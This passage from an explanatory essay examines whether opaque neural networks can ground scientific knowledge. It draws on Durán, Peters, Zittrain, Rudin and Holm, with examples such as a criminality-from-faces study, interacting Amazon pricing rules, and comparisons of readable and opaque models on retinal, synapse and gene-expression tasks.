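*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes Durán's approach as frequentist, which would define reliability as how often the algorithm has been right. But Durán says he prefers to define it as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases. The difference matters when a network relies on shortcuts, which can give it an excellent record at some hospitals but no tendency to be right elsewhere.

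Durán's main example shows why he thinks accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from others, and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán treats this figure as the share of faces classified correctly, though that share would probably be lower. He argues that such a score does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, since it provides no reason to think that faces reveal criminality. He adds that studying the network's inner workings would not provide such a reason either.

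An explanation might still have given a reason for doubt. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noticed that the people without convictions tended to be smiling slightly in the published examples, so the network may have learned to detect expressions. An explanation that pointed to the mouth would have suggested the same thing. Durán's account also works best where scientists already know a good deal about the subject. Scientists had no theory for predicting whether the retina would show signs of a person's sex, so they had to rely on technical performance and on other teams repeating the result.

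#### Trusting people

Science also depends on trust between people, and the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque networks undermine it. Scientists trust colleagues who can take responsibility for their instruments, but nobody can take full responsibility for a network that nobody fully understands. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that this demands too much. Parents, for example, are responsible for a three-year-old whose behaviour they often cannot explain. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may be rationalisations. Science therefore relies on external checks, such as repeated experiments and reporting rules, and developers can apply similar checks to networks.

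Peters admits one difference. A scientist who gives a reason can try to act on it in future, but a network does not adjust itself to fit a post-hoc explanation, so its developers have to adjust it.

### The case for novelty

David Krakauer, a complexity scientist, claimed in a 2020 essay that scientists can increasingly predict things without understanding them. The Santa Fe Institute, which he led, summarizes his view as being that scientific instruments and mathematical models once deepened people's understanding, whereas many of today's best predictive tools defy it. Mind Matters' *Will Ideas or Algorithms Rule Science Tomorrow?* (2020) quotes his example of genomic studies, which can link a disease to thousands of factors that nobody can interpret together.

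Experts relied on predictions they could not explain long before AI. The Transmitter points out that astronomers predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years with epicycles, small circles added to the planets' paths, without understanding why the planets moved as they did. But those astronomers could draw every circle in their model, while someone who uses a large neural network often understands neither what it predicts nor how it works.

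Some evidence suggests that such methods are spreading. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched for 255 techniques in the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025, and found 4.9 million that mentioned at least one. Since about 2015, mentions of deep learning have grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole. Mentions of linear and logistic regression, two readable methods, have grown more slowly than the literature in the health and social sciences. The researchers conclude that opaque methods are displacing readable ones. Their counts cannot fully establish this, because abstracts may omit routine methods, and new studies that use deep learning may add to those that use regression rather than replace them. Over the whole period, logistic regression was the most common technique, at 11% of the publications,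 compared with 4% for deep learning.

#### Unexplained answers that interact

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls answers without explanations "intellectual debt". He accepts that drug discovery has long relied on such answers and that relying on them is often worthwhile. He worries that machine learning extends the practice to many fields at once, and that the unexplained answers will affect one another.

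Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. If nobody knows how two drugs work, their combined effect is hard to predict, so someone has to test the pair. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500, not counting combinations of three or more.

Zittrain also describes two booksellers on Amazon whose prices depended on each other in 2011. One always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other always charged 1.27059 times the first one's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the prices by

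0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.268

At this rate, a book that starts at $100 costs about $1.35 million after 40 rounds. The biologist Michael Eisen found a book about flies on sale for more than $1.7 million. Both rules were readable, so opacity did not cause the problem. But Eisen could work out what had happened from a few days' prices because the rules were simple. He could hardly have done that with two large networks.

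Scientists are starting to build such chains. Goodfire, for example, uses several models in sequence to explain genetic variants, and an error in one can be mistaken for a finding in the next.

#### Who chooses the questions?

Asimov Press suggests that AI could also break with the past by choosing which questions to study. Metformin's mechanism may be unclear, but people found the drug through their own long work, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and scientists decided which questions were worth studying. If AI systems make that choice, they may use concepts that people do not share and produce more findings than any institution can examine, so useful discoveries could go unused.

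The networks that analyze retinas, X-rays, DNA and fly synapses offer little evidence about this, because people chose what each one should predict. The language models tested on BrainBench are more relevant because scientists could use them to choose which experiments to run, although people would still have thought of the questions.

### What researchers can do with a network

Networks are easier to experiment on than a drug's target or an expert's intuition. Researchers can copy a network, run it on the same image twice, change a single pixel, or remove a neuron and restore it. A radiologist who has seen a mammogram cannot see it again as if for the first time, and Evans's team could only alter the images and infer what the radiologists had noticed. Cowley's team ran its model of monkey neurons on far more photographs than anyone could show a monkey. Researchers can also examine every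 part of a network from the start, whereas biologists had to discover what aspirin acts on before they could study the mechanism.

This makes ignorance about networks easier to reduce than many older kinds, but researchers still need evidence about patients or cells. By contrast, doctors knew what aspirin did for patients long before they knew how it worked.

The advantage also depends on access. Méndez Isla and colleagues describe a second layer of opacity since 2022, as scientists adopt commercial language models. The scientist controls only the prompt, while the company keeps the weights and training data. The company can also update the model, so repeating the same test may give a different result.

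### Is opacity avoidable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often accept opaque models for no good reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that different methods tend to perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, test results and diagnoses. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but says developers can make vision models somewhat easier to interpret without losing accuracy.

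For tables, the evidence is mostly on her side. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared opaque methods with generalised additive models on 20 datasets. An additive model draws one curve for each feature and adds up the values:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood marker) + …

People can see from each curve, for example, at what age the risk begins to rise. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Peters also cites comparisons in which simple models matched or beat complex ones, including one by Janela and Bajorath (2022) on predicting how strongly chemical compounds act. However, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that an opaque network beat the best earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Readable models may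 therefore fall somewhat behind in accuracy on tables too.

Simple methods have also done well on some genetic data. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models that predict how a cell's gene expression changes when researchers alter one or two genes, and found that the models did not outperform simple linear baselines. One baseline, used for pairs of genes, just added up the effects of altering each gene alone.

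The results for retinas, synapses, gene expression and monkey neurons allow some rough comparisons:

| Task | Readable method | Opaque method |
|---|---|---|
| Sex from retinal photographs | Measured features: AUC 0.78 | Google's network: AUC 0.97 |
| Transmitter from fly synapse images | Three visible cues: 52% correct, with three options | Network: 87% correct, with six options |
| Differences in gene expression between people | PrediXcan: significant for 921 of 1,570 genes | Enformer: significant for 162 of 1,570 genes |
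| Responses of monkey V4 neurons | Compact model: 0.55 of explainable variance | Large model: 0.60 |

The retinal results come from different groups of people, and Enformer, unlike PrediXcan, was not trained on individuals. Still, the gaps for the two kinds of image are large, and nobody has closed them with features that people can name. PrediXcan cannot handle new variants, and geneticists have no readable model that predicts as much about a new stretch of DNA as AlphaGenome does.

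In 2019, the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm argued that opaque models are worth using in three situations: when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one, when the models give the best results available, and when they inspire people to investigate something new. In her own field, a network can outline the objects in a microscope image, which saves students weeks of work, and a few wrong pixels do no harm. As an example of inspiration, she cites the finding that networks can tell a person's sex from an image of the retina. She agrees that an opaque model cannot by itself reveal causes or provide understanding.

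Rudin and Holm disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin objects to using opaque models for high-stakes decisions, but she accepts that they can help in the search for knowledge, for instance by showing what level of performance is possible. The two disagree mainly about decisions that are both important and based on images, such as reading a mammogram. Holm would use the most accurate system and have a doctor check it, while Rudin would first ask whether a more readable system could do as well.

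So far, image models can sometimes be made partly readable. The BagNet identified a person's sex from retinal images as well as a standard network did, but only its final step is readable. The compact models of V4 neurons are much easier to read, but Cowley's team needed a large opaque model to build them.
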